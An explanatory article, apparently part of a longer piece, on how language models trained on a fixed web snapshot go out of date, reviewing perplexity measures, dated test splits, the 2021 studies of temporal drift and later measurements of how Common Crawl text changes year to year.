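# How language models trained on a fixed snapshot of the web go out of date

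## What does it mean to train a language model on a snapshot of the web?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make one, a developer collects a very large body of text, much of it copied from the web, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts that text well. The copying stops on some date, but training and testing take months, and people then use the finished model for a year or more. Meanwhile, prices, governments and the words in the news keep changing.

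Most large developers publish a model's stated cutoff, the date after which they say its training data contains nothing. OpenAI's documentation gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for *GPT-6 Astra*. The model launched on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so its newest training text was four months old by then. Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026. Anthropic has committed not to retire the model before 9 June 2027, when its newest training text will be more than sixteen months old. Anthropic also warns, in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, that its models may not be aware of events after their cutoffs. The oldest cutoff listed there is August 2023, for Claude Opus 3. A stated cutoff is the developer's description of its data, and tests can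 show that the model's knowledge ends at a different date, its effective cutoff.

Researchers call a model stale when they test it on text or events later than its training data, so staleness depends on the test as well as the model. Claude Opus 3, for example, is stale on news from 2026 but not on news from 2019.

### Tokens and parameters

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), an early DeepMind study of how language models age, used a list of 50,259 tokens. Its tokenizer could split "contactless" into "contact" and "less". Because the list includes short fragments, an old model can still spell out a word coined after its developer made the list, but it gives that word a very low probability.

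The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". Training repeats this prediction at an enormous number of positions in real text. Each time, it slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a little more probability to the token that actually came next. The main model in the DeepMind study had 287 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

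A language model learns facts from its training text rather than having them entered one by one. If the text often continues "New Zealand's prime minister," with "Jacinda Ardern", the model's parameters come to favour that continuation, and its knowledge of who governs New Zealand consists of tendencies like this one. The text does not consistently mark which statements are still true.

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed unless the developer trains it again. If a user types that New Zealand has a new prime minister, the model will take account of it for the rest of the conversation, because the sentence is now part of the text it is continuing. The parameters don't change, so another user's conversation starts without the correction.

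A model can be tested in two ways. In a closed-book test, it gets only the question and must answer from its trained parameters. In an open-book test, the prompt also contains documents that may hold the answer, often because a search engine has just found them. OpenAI lists web search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra can use, and a chatbot using that tool can answer correctly about last week's news. Such an answer is evidence of how well the search works and how well the model reads. We can learn very little about the parameters from it, so most attempts to measure staleness begin with closed-book tests.

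### Where the text comes from

The nonprofit Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2008 and makes them available for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. Each release, called a snapshot or dump, is a copy of the pages its crawler fetched over a short period.

Google built a training set called C4 by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot, and used it to train its T5 models in 2019. OpenAI took more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from filtered Common Crawl data. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 found that at least 64% were trained on filtered Common Crawl data. Later training sets tend to pool many snapshots. FineWeb-Edu, a public collection that researchers often use, spans Common Crawl data from 2013 to 2025.

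Common Crawl's most recent snapshot, described in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), contains 2.20 billion pages fetched from 41.2 million hosts between 6 and 19 November. About 35% of them (767.9 million) came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The rest came from addresses already in the archive, though some of those pages will have changed since they were last fetched.

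A snapshot holds whatever the crawler found online at the time, which might be a recipe from 2009 next to a news report from that morning. This makes it a poor record of what people wrote during the crawl. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) note that much of the text in a training set is years old before training starts. The date of a snapshot is only the latest possible date for the text in it, and for many pages nobody has a reliable date of writing.

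### Loss and perplexity

To measure how well a model predicts a text, researchers record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, change its sign and average the results to get the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. The loss is their average, 1.386, and the perplexity is *e* to the power 1.386, which is 4. This means that the model did as well, on average, as one that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens at every step. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

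One badly predicted token can raise this figure a lot. If the third token is a name that has only just entered the news, the model may give it a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/8. The loss then rises to 2.079 and the perplexity doubles to 8, even though the model predicts the other two tokens as well as before. In a long text, one such name raises the average much less. When the average rises, the model may have become slightly worse at everything or far worse at a few words, and you can't tell which from the average alone.

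Perplexities from different studies are rarely comparable, partly because some are computed per token and others per word. Lazaridou and colleagues trained their models on tokens but computed test perplexity per word, adding up the negative log probabilities of each word's tokens. Suppose a model reads "contactless" as two tokens, "contact" and "less", and gives each a probability of 1/4. The same predictions give a perplexity of 4 per token and 16 per word, because the whole word has a probability of 1/16.

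The text itself also varies in difficulty. In the DeepMind data, some months had longer documents, and models of any age had higher perplexity on them. If a model has a perplexity of 20 on articles from January and 22 on articles from December, the December articles may simply be harder. A rise in one model's perplexity over time is weak evidence of staleness without a comparison.

### Random splits and dated splits

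A model can score well on text it has already seen, so researchers hold some text back for testing. They usually pick a small share of the documents at random as the test set and train on the rest.

The reason for this convention is that if every document is an independent draw from one unchanging source, the loss on held-out documents is an unbiased estimate of the loss on future documents from that source. Thomas and colleagues illustrate what happens when this assumption fails with an early contest in reading handwritten digits, run by the US standards agency NIST. Census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the official test digits. Systems with error rates under 1% on held-out census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later rebuilt the data as MNIST, which became a standard benchmark, by including digits from both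 groups in both the training set and the test set.

Mixing the groups was a sensible fix for handwriting, since digits from both groups were available. The same fix is impossible for text that changes over time, because nobody can put next year's text into this year's training set. But a random split of old web text mixes the periods this way, so every period in the test set is also in the training set.

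Suppose a researcher trains a language model on news articles from 2016 to 2019, holding back one in a hundred at random as a test set. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent called Novichok. A few reports of the poisoning will be in the test set and almost all the rest in the training set. The model learns the names, the place and the poison from the training articles, so it predicts the test articles well. Its score fairly measures how well it handles unseen articles from 2016 to 2019. But people will use the model on articles from 2020 onwards, and the score doesn't measure how much worse it will do on those.

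A dated split separates training data from test data by time. For example, a researcher might train on everything up to the end of 2017 and test on 2018 and 2019. The whole Skripal affair then falls after the training data ends, as future events do for any model in use.

This model is stale on its test set. To measure the effect, researchers usually compare it with a control model that has the same number of parameters and trains on the same amount of text, but whose training text includes other documents from the test period. Both models are tested on the same documents, so a month of unusually difficult articles raises the perplexity of both. More training text generally makes a better model, so a control with extra text would make the effect of staleness look larger than it is. Using this design, Lazaridou and colleagues found that perplexity was 6 to 16% higher for the stale models than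 for the controls.

Researchers in this field report results either as a percentage rise in perplexity or as a difference in loss. If the control has a perplexity of 20 and the stale model 22, the rise is 10%, and the difference in loss is the natural logarithm of 22/20, about 0.095. The two numbers are nearly equal for small gaps, so a loss gap of 0.05 is a rise of about 5% in perplexity. Neither number measures the share of questions a model answers wrongly.

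Random splits also risk contamination, where parts of a test appear in the training data. News sites reprint each other's stories, and people post test questions and answers online. A test set from after the training period largely avoids this. Lazaridou and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that several tests used on GPT-3 dated from 2014 to 2017, while the Common Crawl part of its training data covered 2016 to 2019. GPT-3's developers had searched for overlapping passages and removed them. Lazaridou and colleagues doubted that this solved the problem, since the removal could itself create a correlation between training and test text that a model could exploit.

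Splitting text into training and test sets by date is only as reliable as the dates. News articles and scientific abstracts come with dates, and the DeepMind study used those two kinds of text. Ordinary web pages are harder to date. If a researcher treats the November 2026 snapshot as text written in November 2026, the test set will include many old pages that also appear in earlier snapshots. A stale model will predict those pages well because it trained on them, so the researcher will underestimate how much staleness hurts its predictions.

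### What changes after the cutoff

A model meets three kinds of change in text from after its cutoff, and the tests for them differ.

New facts are about events that happened after the training text ended. A model trained on text up to 2017 has no information about the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. It can decline or guess if asked who the victims were without being given a source. If the prompt includes a newspaper report on the poisoning, the model has a good chance of answering correctly, because nothing in its training text contradicts the report.

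Replaced facts are harder to handle, because the old answer is in the training text, often many times. Lazaridou and colleagues give the example "Has the USA ever had a female Vice President?" The right answer was no until Kamala Harris took office on 20 January 2021, and has been yes since. A model trained on text from before 2020 has good evidence for "no" and may answer with complete confidence. In the open-book version, a current document in the prompt has to outweigh what the model learned, so this question is harder than the one about Salisbury.

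A model can also go out of date without getting any fact wrong, because words and topics shift. "COVID-19" did not occur in any text before the end of 2019. The name "Novichok" is decades old but was rare in the news until 2018, so an older model gives it too little probability in an article about a poisoning. Whole subjects also become more or less common. A model from 2019 has "mask" and "lockdown" in its training data and can define both, but it will underestimate how often they appear in a newspaper from April 2020. Thomas and colleagues measured this kind of drift in vocabulary, grammar and subject matter across the web.

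One event can cause all of these kinds of change. The COVID-19 pandemic was a new fact, it added a word to the language, and the answer to "How many people have been infected by COVID-19?" went out of date daily. Question sets mostly test new and replaced facts. Loss reflects every kind of change, in proportion to its effect on the probabilities of the actual tokens, so it can rise a lot even when the model knows only slightly fewer of the current facts. It can also stay almost the same when an important fact changes. Swapping "no" for "yes" barely affects the average loss over a long article, even though that word is all that matters to the person who asked.

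## What did the 2021 studies of static training find?

The finding that staleness raises perplexity by 6 to 16% comes from a 2021 DeepMind study by Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues. The first version, *Pitfalls of Static Language Modelling*, described the main experiments, and the final version, *Mind the Gap*, appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Lazaridou and colleagues objected to the usual practice of training a model once and testing it on text from the same years, which they called static language modelling. They wanted to know how much worse a model does on text from later years, and whether the drop in performance grows with time.

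That year, three other groups tested whether outdated text also hurts models on practical tasks, such as sorting news articles by subject. Their findings ranged from severe harm to none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group held fixed in its experiments.

### The stale model and its control

The DeepMind experiment used three collections of dated text. Lazaridou and colleagues took 22.65 gigabytes of training text from WMT News Crawl, a public collection of news articles from 2007 to 2019. They built the second collection, CustomNews, themselves, with 396 gigabytes of English news dated 1969 to 2020. The third was 0.72 gigabytes of abstracts from arXiv, a public archive of research papers. They removed near-duplicates from all three.

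Every model in the main experiment was a Transformer-XL with 18 layers and 287 million parameters. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, predicts the next token from a limited stretch of earlier text, called its context. Transformer-XL also keeps a memory of the text before that stretch. In these tests, the context and memory together covered 2,624 tokens, several times the length of an average WMT article.

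Lazaridou and colleagues trained the stale model on everything up to the end of September 2017, used the last three months of 2017 to choose settings, and tested the model on 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019, or 24,000 in all. The test documents were between three and 27 months newer than the newest training text.

To build the control's training set, the researchers started with documents from the end of 2019, left out the test documents, and worked backwards until they had as much text as the stale model was trained on. The control therefore had text from 2018 and 2019 in place of the oldest documents in the stale model's set, so any advantage it shows comes from this swap.

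Some months have harder articles than others, so Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two models month by month. Suppose the stale model's perplexity rises 14%, from 21 in January 2018 to 24 in December 2019, while the control's rises 10%, from 20 to 22. Most of the stale model's increase is then due to harder articles. The effect of staleness is how far its perplexity is above the control's, which grows from 5% to 9%.

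### How much worse the stale model did

Over the whole test period, the perplexities were:

| Corpus | Control | Stale model | Rise | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |

On WMT, the stale model's perplexity is 22.45 and the control's is 21.11, a difference of 6.3%. The difference in loss is the natural logarithm of 22.45/21.11, about 0.062, so the stale model gave the actual next word, on (geometric) average, about 94% of the probability that the control gave it. The first version of the paper put the rise for arXiv at 8.37% because of a subtraction error. The correct figure is 7.9%, from 21.38 to 23.07.

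The controls differ in how much of their training text comes from the test period (last column), which matters when comparing the gaps between models. The share is only 6.3% for the WMT control, or roughly 1.4 GB. (That 6.3% appears twice in the WMT row is a coincidence.) For CustomNews it is more than a third, or roughly 138 GB, because the number of documents in that dataset grew very quickly in its last years. The CustomNews control therefore had much more chance to learn about 2018 and 2019, and the gap between it and its stale counterpart is the largest of the three.

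Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger rises on CustomNews and arXiv to this. The percentages therefore depend on the control as well as the stale model. If the WMT control had been trained on more news from 2018 and 2019, it would probably have predicted the test articles better, and the same stale model would have looked more outdated. So the 16% is poor evidence that models go out of date two and a half times as fast on CustomNews as on WMT. With only three corpora, which also differ in size and subject, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the control's share of recent text.

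On German news, the stale model's perplexity was 30.87, 15.2% higher than the control's 26.79. On all three corpora, the gap between the two models grew over the 24 months. To check that 2018 and 2019 were not unusual, Lazaridou and colleagues repeated the experiment with earlier pairs of test years and found similar curves. They also trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, with cutoffs every six months from September 2012 to September 2017. On the same articles from 2018 and 2019, models with earlier cutoffs did worse. In 2026, Thomas and colleagues found that loss on general web text also grows smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text.

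### Which words the stale model got wrong

Lazaridou and colleagues sorted the test words into parts of speech to see where the rise in perplexity came from. The stale model did as well as the control on pronouns and conjunctions. It did worse on common nouns, verbs and adjectives, and common nouns drove the overall trend because there are so many of them. Its performance declined fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The names it predicted badly included Jair Bolsonaro, who won Brazil's presidency in 2018, Mike Pompeo, who became US secretary of state that year, and Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist.

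The decline was also faster in some subjects than others. Lazaridou and colleagues used a statistical method to group words that tend to occur together into topics, and found that politics and sport changed faster than average. In the Brexit articles they examined, "remain" and "leave" were common in early 2018, because journalists were still discussing the referendum. As the deadline for leaving approached, "deal" and "Boris Johnson" became more common. All these words were in the stale model's training data, but how often they appeared, and which words they appeared with, had since changed.

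The study also measured perplexity on "emerging new words", which occurred at least 50 times in the test articles and were either absent from the stale model's training text or at least five times rarer there. On WMT, 287 words met this definition, including "Novichok" and the name of Jacinda Ardern, who became New Zealand's prime minister in late 2017. The stale model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall figure of 22.45. That ratio overstates the effect of staleness, because names are harder for any model to predict than words like "the".

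These 287 words can't explain most of the gap between the two models either. Their 87,636 mentions make up about 0.7% of the test text. Even if we generously assume that they were no harder for the control model than average words, a rough calculation shows that they account for less than a fifth of the difference in loss on WMT. Most of the gap must come from familiar words in changed circumstances, as in the Brexit articles.

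Part of the gap came from the tokenizer. Each model's tokenizer was built from a sample of its own training text. The control's had single tokens for "MeToo" and "impeach", while the stale model's split them into "Me", "T", "oo" and "impe", "ach". On words that the two tokenizers split differently, the stale model's perplexity was 650 and the control's was 100. Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a stale model with the control's tokenizer, and its perplexity on WMT was 22.02 instead of 22.45. They correctly concluded that outdated parameters do more harm than an outdated tokenizer, but the tokenizer still accounts for about a third of the gap (0.43 of 1.34 points).

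### Copying a new word from earlier in the article

A model can predict a word that was absent from its training data if the word appears earlier in the text it is processing. The stale model's perplexity on emerging words was 695 at their first mention in an article and 76 at the second, if the first mention was still within the 2,624 tokens that the model could use. The Transformer can copy earlier tokens, so a single mention of "Skripals" made the next one far easier to predict.

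If the first mention was no longer in the model's context, the perplexity at the second was 2,719, far higher than at the first. Such cases are unusual, since the average WMT article has only 551 words. A writer who goes thousands of words without repeating a name has probably moved on to another subject, which might explain why the repeat is so hard to predict.

The copying result shows that the stale model lacked information rather than having trouble with new words themselves, and a few words in the context supplied some of that information. In the final version of the study, Lazaridou and colleagues also supplied new information by continuing to train the stale model on the test articles in date order. This slowed the decline but did not stop it.

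### A larger model and two tests with questions

In 2021, developers were improving language models mainly by making them bigger. To test whether size would also help with staleness, Lazaridou and colleagues trained stale models with 448 million parameters, about 56% more than the main models, on WMT and CustomNews. The larger models had lower perplexity in every period, as expected, but their gap with the control grew about as fast as the smaller models' gap, with no statistically significant difference in slope.

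This makes sense for new facts, since adding parameters can't give a model the result of an election held after its training text ended. But the test compared only two nearby sizes, and finding no significant difference between them is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. Lazaridou and colleagues also compared the larger stale models with the original 287-million-parameter controls, so the fall in level shows only that larger models predict text better, not how much newer text would have helped them.

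Perplexity also doesn't directly measure what most people want from a model, so the final version added two question-answering tests. The first had 438 closed-book questions about who held a political office on a given date, such as the governor of Texas on 5 September 2019. The stale model did worse on these than a model with newer training text. In the second test, the prompt contained a CNN article and a question about it. For example, one prompt paired an article on the trial of the footballer Steven Gerrard with a question about whom the Liverpool court had cleared. Both models scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

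The contrast is expected, because the article contains the answer and the model only has to find it. Among the officeholder questions, the answer to the Texas question is Greg Abbott, who had been governor since 2015, and the answer to another is Justin Trudeau, who became Canada's prime minister the same year. A model trained on no text after 2017 can answer both correctly. Only questions about offices that changed hands after the training text ended can show that a model is out of date, so an average over all the questions will understate the problem for those offices.

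### When better prediction does not help

The other 2021 studies tested a different way of using language models. At the time, developers who wanted to sort documents usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, which means training it a little more on examples that people had labelled with the right answer. Both the pretraining text and the labelled examples can be out of date. Before fine-tuning, developers can continue pretraining on newer unlabelled text, which is usually much cheaper than new labels.

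In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) tested how models trained on comments from one month perform on comments from other months. They used BERT, a Google model that learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. They made 36 copies, one for each month from March 2017 to February 2020, and trained each further on one million comments from that month, taken from two news forums on the discussion site Reddit. As a control, they trained another copy on one million comments spread over all three years. They then tested every monthly copy on political Reddit comments from every month, 1,296 tests in all.

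The date of the text affected how well models predicted words. On political comments from its own month, a monthly copy had 1% lower perplexity than the control on average. On comments from other months it usually did worse than the control, and the gap grew as the months got further away. The April 2017 copy was 5.7% worse than the control on comments from December 2019. The copies also did better on comments from before their month than on comments from after it, perhaps because people keep mentioning an event for a while after it happens and rarely mention it before.

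Röttger and Pierrehumbert then fine-tuned the models to guess which of five political forums a comment came from. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses members of a class or wrongly includes others. Random guessing would score 20. A BERT model with no continued pretraining did better with fresh labels, scoring 45.41 with 20,000 labelled comments from the test month and 43.21 with labels from the whole period.

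The date of the unlabelled comments used for continued pretraining made almost no difference. With fresh labels, BERT scored 46.02 after continued pretraining on news comments from all months and 46.12 after using comments from the test month. With only 2,000 labelled comments, the two scores were 40.19 and 40.38, against 37.59 with no continued pretraining. Continued pretraining on news comments therefore helped BERT, especially when labels were scarce.

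To find out why, Röttger and Pierrehumbert looked at which words the monthly copies predicted better than the control. Proper nouns were under 5% of the words tested but accounted for 37% of the improvement. Most of the gain on proper nouns came from a small group tied to news events, such as "2019-nCov", an early name for the COVID-19 virus, and "Kavanaugh", the judge whom the US Senate confirmed to the Supreme Court in October 2018. People used his name in all five political forums that month, so knowing it helps a model predict the words in a comment but does little to help it identify which forum the comment came from.

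This explains how a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at a task. It also limits the result to tasks of this kind. Röttger and Pierrehumbert expected fresher text to help more when events concern only one of the classes, such as when a model must tell regional news sites apart.

### The age of the labels

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, ran more than 500 experiments on a wider range of tasks using GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The eight tasks, each with at least five years of data, included guessing a US politician's party from a tweet, telling which of three publishers ran a news article, summarising news, and guessing how many stars a reviewer gave a restaurant.

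The researchers kept the test set fixed and varied the year of the labelled training data, using the same amount each time, so that differences in difficulty between test years wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of outdated labels. For each task, they calculated how many points the score fell for each step in time between the labels and the test. In predicting party affiliation, for example, a model trained on labels from 2020 scored an F1 of 78.0 on tweets from 2020, while one trained on labels from 2015 scored 48.4, a loss of 5.9 points a year. On tweets from 2015, using labels from 2020 lost 9.1 points a year. For each test year, they fitted a line through the results for all training years, and the slopes averaged a loss of 7.7 points a year.

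Models lost 5.5 points for each two-year period when identifying a news publisher. For summaries, the loss was 1.4 points on a measure of overlap with a human summary, which was more than the difference between the best three systems on the public leaderboard. Performance at predicting star ratings hardly changed, falling 0.3 points a year. Losses could differ greatly between tasks on the same kind of text. Models lost only 1 point per step when deciding whether a name in a tweet referred to a person, place or organisation, compared with 7.7 for party affiliation.

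Luu and colleagues then crossed the age of the labels with the age of the unlabelled text. These are the F1 scores for party affiliation on tweets from 2020:

| Pretraining | Labels from 2015 | Labels from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| GPT-2 with continued pretraining on 2015 tweets | 47.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-2 with continued pretraining on 2020 tweets | 50.8 | 78.3 |

Replacing old labels with new ones raised the score by about 30 points, while continued pretraining on newer tweets raised it by at most 2.4 points. Most of the tasks showed a similar pattern, and Luu and colleagues concluded that new unlabelled text cannot replace new labels.

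The results for one of their tasks don't fit this well. A model had to tell from a paper's abstract which of two AI conferences had published it. With labels from 2009 to 2011, GPT-2 scored 72.0 on papers from 2018 to 2020. Continued pretraining on recent abstracts raised this to 86.0, above the 85.0 it reached with recent labels and no continued pretraining. But continued pretraining on the same abstracts lowered the score with recent labels from 85.0 to 79.4, so the results for this task may be erratic.

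The large drop in the party-affiliation scores is also partly due to a change in the balance of the classes. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. A model that learned to guess "Republican" when in doubt would get worse even if politicians' language stayed the same. Luu and colleagues recognized that changes in the task and changes in language were hard to separate, and did not try to separate them. *Time Waits for No One!* shows how much scores fall when a model is trained on old labels, but not how much of the fall comes from the change in class balance.

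*TARDIS* (2025) made some progress on this. It corrects a fine-tuned model by adding a vector to its internal activations, and it used some of the same tasks. The correction worked best in one direction for party affiliation and in the opposite direction for news classification. The researchers had expected this pattern if changes in label proportions mattered more for party affiliation and changes in vocabulary mattered more for news.

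### A fixed model can improve as it ages

In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) concluded that the performance of pretrained models need not deteriorate over time. They defined deterioration as one fixed model doing worse on each later test set, and distinguished it from temporal adaptation, the gain a developer can get by retraining on more recent labels.

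They tested four tasks where the right answer does not depend on the date. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, a model based on BERT with more pretraining. In the first two columns of scores, the model is trained on labeled data from the earliest period and tested on the next period, then on the last. In the final column, the training labels come from the period just before the last.

| Task | Data | Oldest labels, next period | Oldest labels, last period | Newest labels, last period |
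|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters in news | 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Subject of news articles | 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The fixed model got worse at identifying the subject of news articles but better at judging reviews and at finding names. In name-finding, the score of the model with 2014 labels rose from 67.8 to 77.8 between 2018 and 2019, and that of the model with 2017 labels rose from 68.6 to 78.3, because the 2019 tweets were easier for every model. A fixed model's score on successive test sets therefore depends on both how out of date the model is and how hard each test is. This problem led Lazaridou and colleagues to compare every month with a control.

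The last two columns avoid it, because they compare both models on the same test. In all four tasks, the model trained on newer labels scored higher, by 1.2 to 8.4 points. So "no deterioration" in this study is compatible with a real loss in performance from being out of date, and the results agree with those of Luu and colleagues better than the two papers' summaries suggest.

Agarwal and Nenkova also showed how much pretraining protects a model by training networks that started from random word representations and learned only from labelled data. A network trained on labels from 2014 scored 21.8 at finding names in tweets from 2015 and 10.1 on those from 2019. Among pretrained models, larger ones generally lost less with time. In identifying the subjects of news articles, RoBERTa's score fell by 6.0 points and a smaller version's by 7.6. Agarwal and Nenkova contrast this with the DeepMind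 finding that size did not change the rate of decline. However, the studies measured different things, and the smaller versions differ from the full models in more than size.

Because new human labels are expensive, one 2021 study tested labels made by a model. A model trained on old labels was used to label newer text, and a second model was then trained on both sets. This helped on all three tasks tested. For finding names with BERT, the average gain was 2.3 points, against 1.1 from replacing the old human labels with new ones. The comparison slightly favors the method, because the second model had more training examples. Training on old and new human labels together did better still. Continued pretraining on newer text was unreliable. On the same task, it raised BERT's score by 0.8 points and lowered RoBERTa's by the same amount.

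### How the findings fit together

Perplexity depends on every word in a text, while performance on a task depends only on the words that separate one answer from another. A model can judge whether a restaurant review is positive without knowing who governs New Zealand. But when the answer is a fact that has changed, such as who holds an office, old training text directly hurts the model's performance. Agarwal and Nenkova deliberately left out tasks whose answers change, and expected question answering to deteriorate. They cited the DeepMind tests and a study from the same year by Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues, who tried telling a model the date.

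*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) supports this account. It compared models trained with and without labelled tweets from the test period on five Twitter tasks, keeping the amount of training data equal. Without those tweets, scores fell on average by 4.5 points for detecting hate speech, 2.4 for finding names, 1.7 for working out what a name referred to and 0.8 for classifying topics. Scores for sentiment did not fall. The hate-speech tweets came from searches for particular events, so names mattered there too, though part of the drop came from a change in the proportion of hateful tweets. Models whose pretraining text covered the test period lost about as much as the others.

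These task studies don't settle how much the age of the original pretraining text matters. Röttger and Pierrehumbert started from a BERT that Google had trained on Wikipedia and books, and varied a relatively small amount of extra text. Luu and colleagues did the same with GPT-2. Agarwal and Nenkova noted that the pretraining data of BERT and RoBERTa overlapped in time with all of their test periods, so it probably already covered many of the events. They argued that the overlap changed little, based on two older sets of word representations whose pretraining text ended before some of the test periods. But they also called for a cleaner experiment, with models trained from scratch on text from different periods.

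Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of that kind in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretraining 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text, some collected at different times. They found that a time gap between the pretraining text and the test made results worse, and that fine-tuning did not make up for it. The effect also grew with model size, which is a reason not to rely on the 448-million-parameter result. The 2021 finding that labels matter more is therefore safest when limited to models whose pretraining is already fairly recent, where a developer gains more from new labels than from a little more new text.

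Most people who use a chatbot today type a question without any labelled examples of the right answer, and the model answers from its pretraining and whatever is in the prompt. The 2021 experiment closest to this is the test on officeholders, where the stale model did worse.

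## How does web text change from year to year, and what does that cost a model?

The 2021 studies used news, scientific abstracts, reviews and social media posts, but most of the text in a modern training set comes from ordinary web pages. A recipe or a company's contact page may stay the same for ten years, so it wasn't obvious that web text as a whole changes fast enough to matter. In 2026, Thomas and colleagues measured how three public training sets changed over time, then trained a separate model on each year's text to see how much the changes hurt performance.

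All three sets are filtered versions of Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu, introduced in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), keeps 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. DCLM-Baseline comes from a project to compare ways of filtering the same 240 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion tokens of crawled English text, plus 1.9 trillion that a model generated.

Studies of this kind normally date a document by the year the crawler fetched it, though the author may have written it decades earlier, as Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *DatedGPT*. Snapshots still lean towards recent writing. Longpre and colleagues counted mentions of the years 2000 to 2025 in versions of C4 collected at four different times. The year of collection came up often, and mentions dropped off quickly about five years before it.

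### How the text changed

Thomas and colleagues first measured simple properties of the documents, including their length, how often different tokens and parts of speech occur, and how much a compression program can shrink them, since repetitive text shrinks more. All three training sets changed on these measures over the years.

To compare the content of the documents, they used an encoder, a model that turns a document into a list of numbers so that documents with similar content get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each year and measured how far the average moved. To put that distance in context, they compared it with the distances between the three training sets in 2013. Over the whole period, the average within one set moved about as far as the 2013 distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, and about half as far as the one between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. The text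 therefore changed over time about as much as it would have if it had been selected with another developer's filter.

The average could move because the documents became more varied or more alike, or because the whole collection shifted. To find out, Thomas and colleagues measured the distance from each document to its tenth-nearest neighbour. With both encoders they report on, this distance changed less than 10% as much as the average did, so the average moved mostly because the whole collection shifted.

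The quality scores that come with each set stayed fairly stable. Longpre and colleagues had found that quality declined in newer versions of C4, using a classifier that rewards text resembling books and Wikipedia. Those versions also had more characters outside the basic English set, perhaps because of emojis or foreign-language text, and were slightly less toxic. The developers of the three newer sets had already removed pages that scored badly, which may be why Thomas and colleagues saw no similar decline. Filtering by quality evidently doesn't stop the text from changing in other ways.

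### Changes in the web and changes in the crawl

Some of this drift comes from people writing about new events and products, and some comes from the crawler. Common Crawl has never held more than a small part of the web. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes the project's main crawl engineer, who calls the idea that it contains the entire web "absolutely not true". A snapshot is therefore a sample, and its contents can change because the sampling changed.

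Common Crawl changed its sampling a great deal in 2017. In the preceding years, its crawler had worked through lists of addresses donated by others. Early in 2017, it added every page it could reach within two links of a million leading domains. The April crawl started from the home pages of the top 16 million hosts, and later crawls started from the top 50 million and then the top 80 million. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl announced that over 900 million of the 3.65 billion addresses in the October crawl were new to the archive. The share of a crawl's addresses that also appeared in the previous crawl fell from 56% in April to about 3% in October.

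A 2018 web snapshot includes kinds of sites that the crawler rarely visited in 2015. A model trained on the 2015 snapshot will predict those pages badly, even if they were already online in 2015 and haven't changed since. These errors matter to anyone who uses the model on such pages, but they come from narrow coverage rather than age.

More recently, machine-written text has become common. Thomas and colleagues estimated how likely each document was to be machine-written, and the estimate rises sharply in the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Programs that detect machine-written text make mistakes, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any particular percentage. Machine-written text may also make the web text of later years easier to predict, because language models tend to predict each other's writing well. If so, a model's loss on new text could fall even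 as its knowledge of the world goes out of date.

### One model for each year

To measure how much the drift hurts performance, Thomas and colleagues trained one model on each year's text from each training set. Every model had about 411 million parameters and trained on 8,231,321,600 tokens, about 20 per parameter. They tested each model on text from every year, using about 67 million tokens per test. All the models used the same tokenizer, so none of the decline can come from an outdated tokenizer, which caused part of the gap in the DeepMind study.

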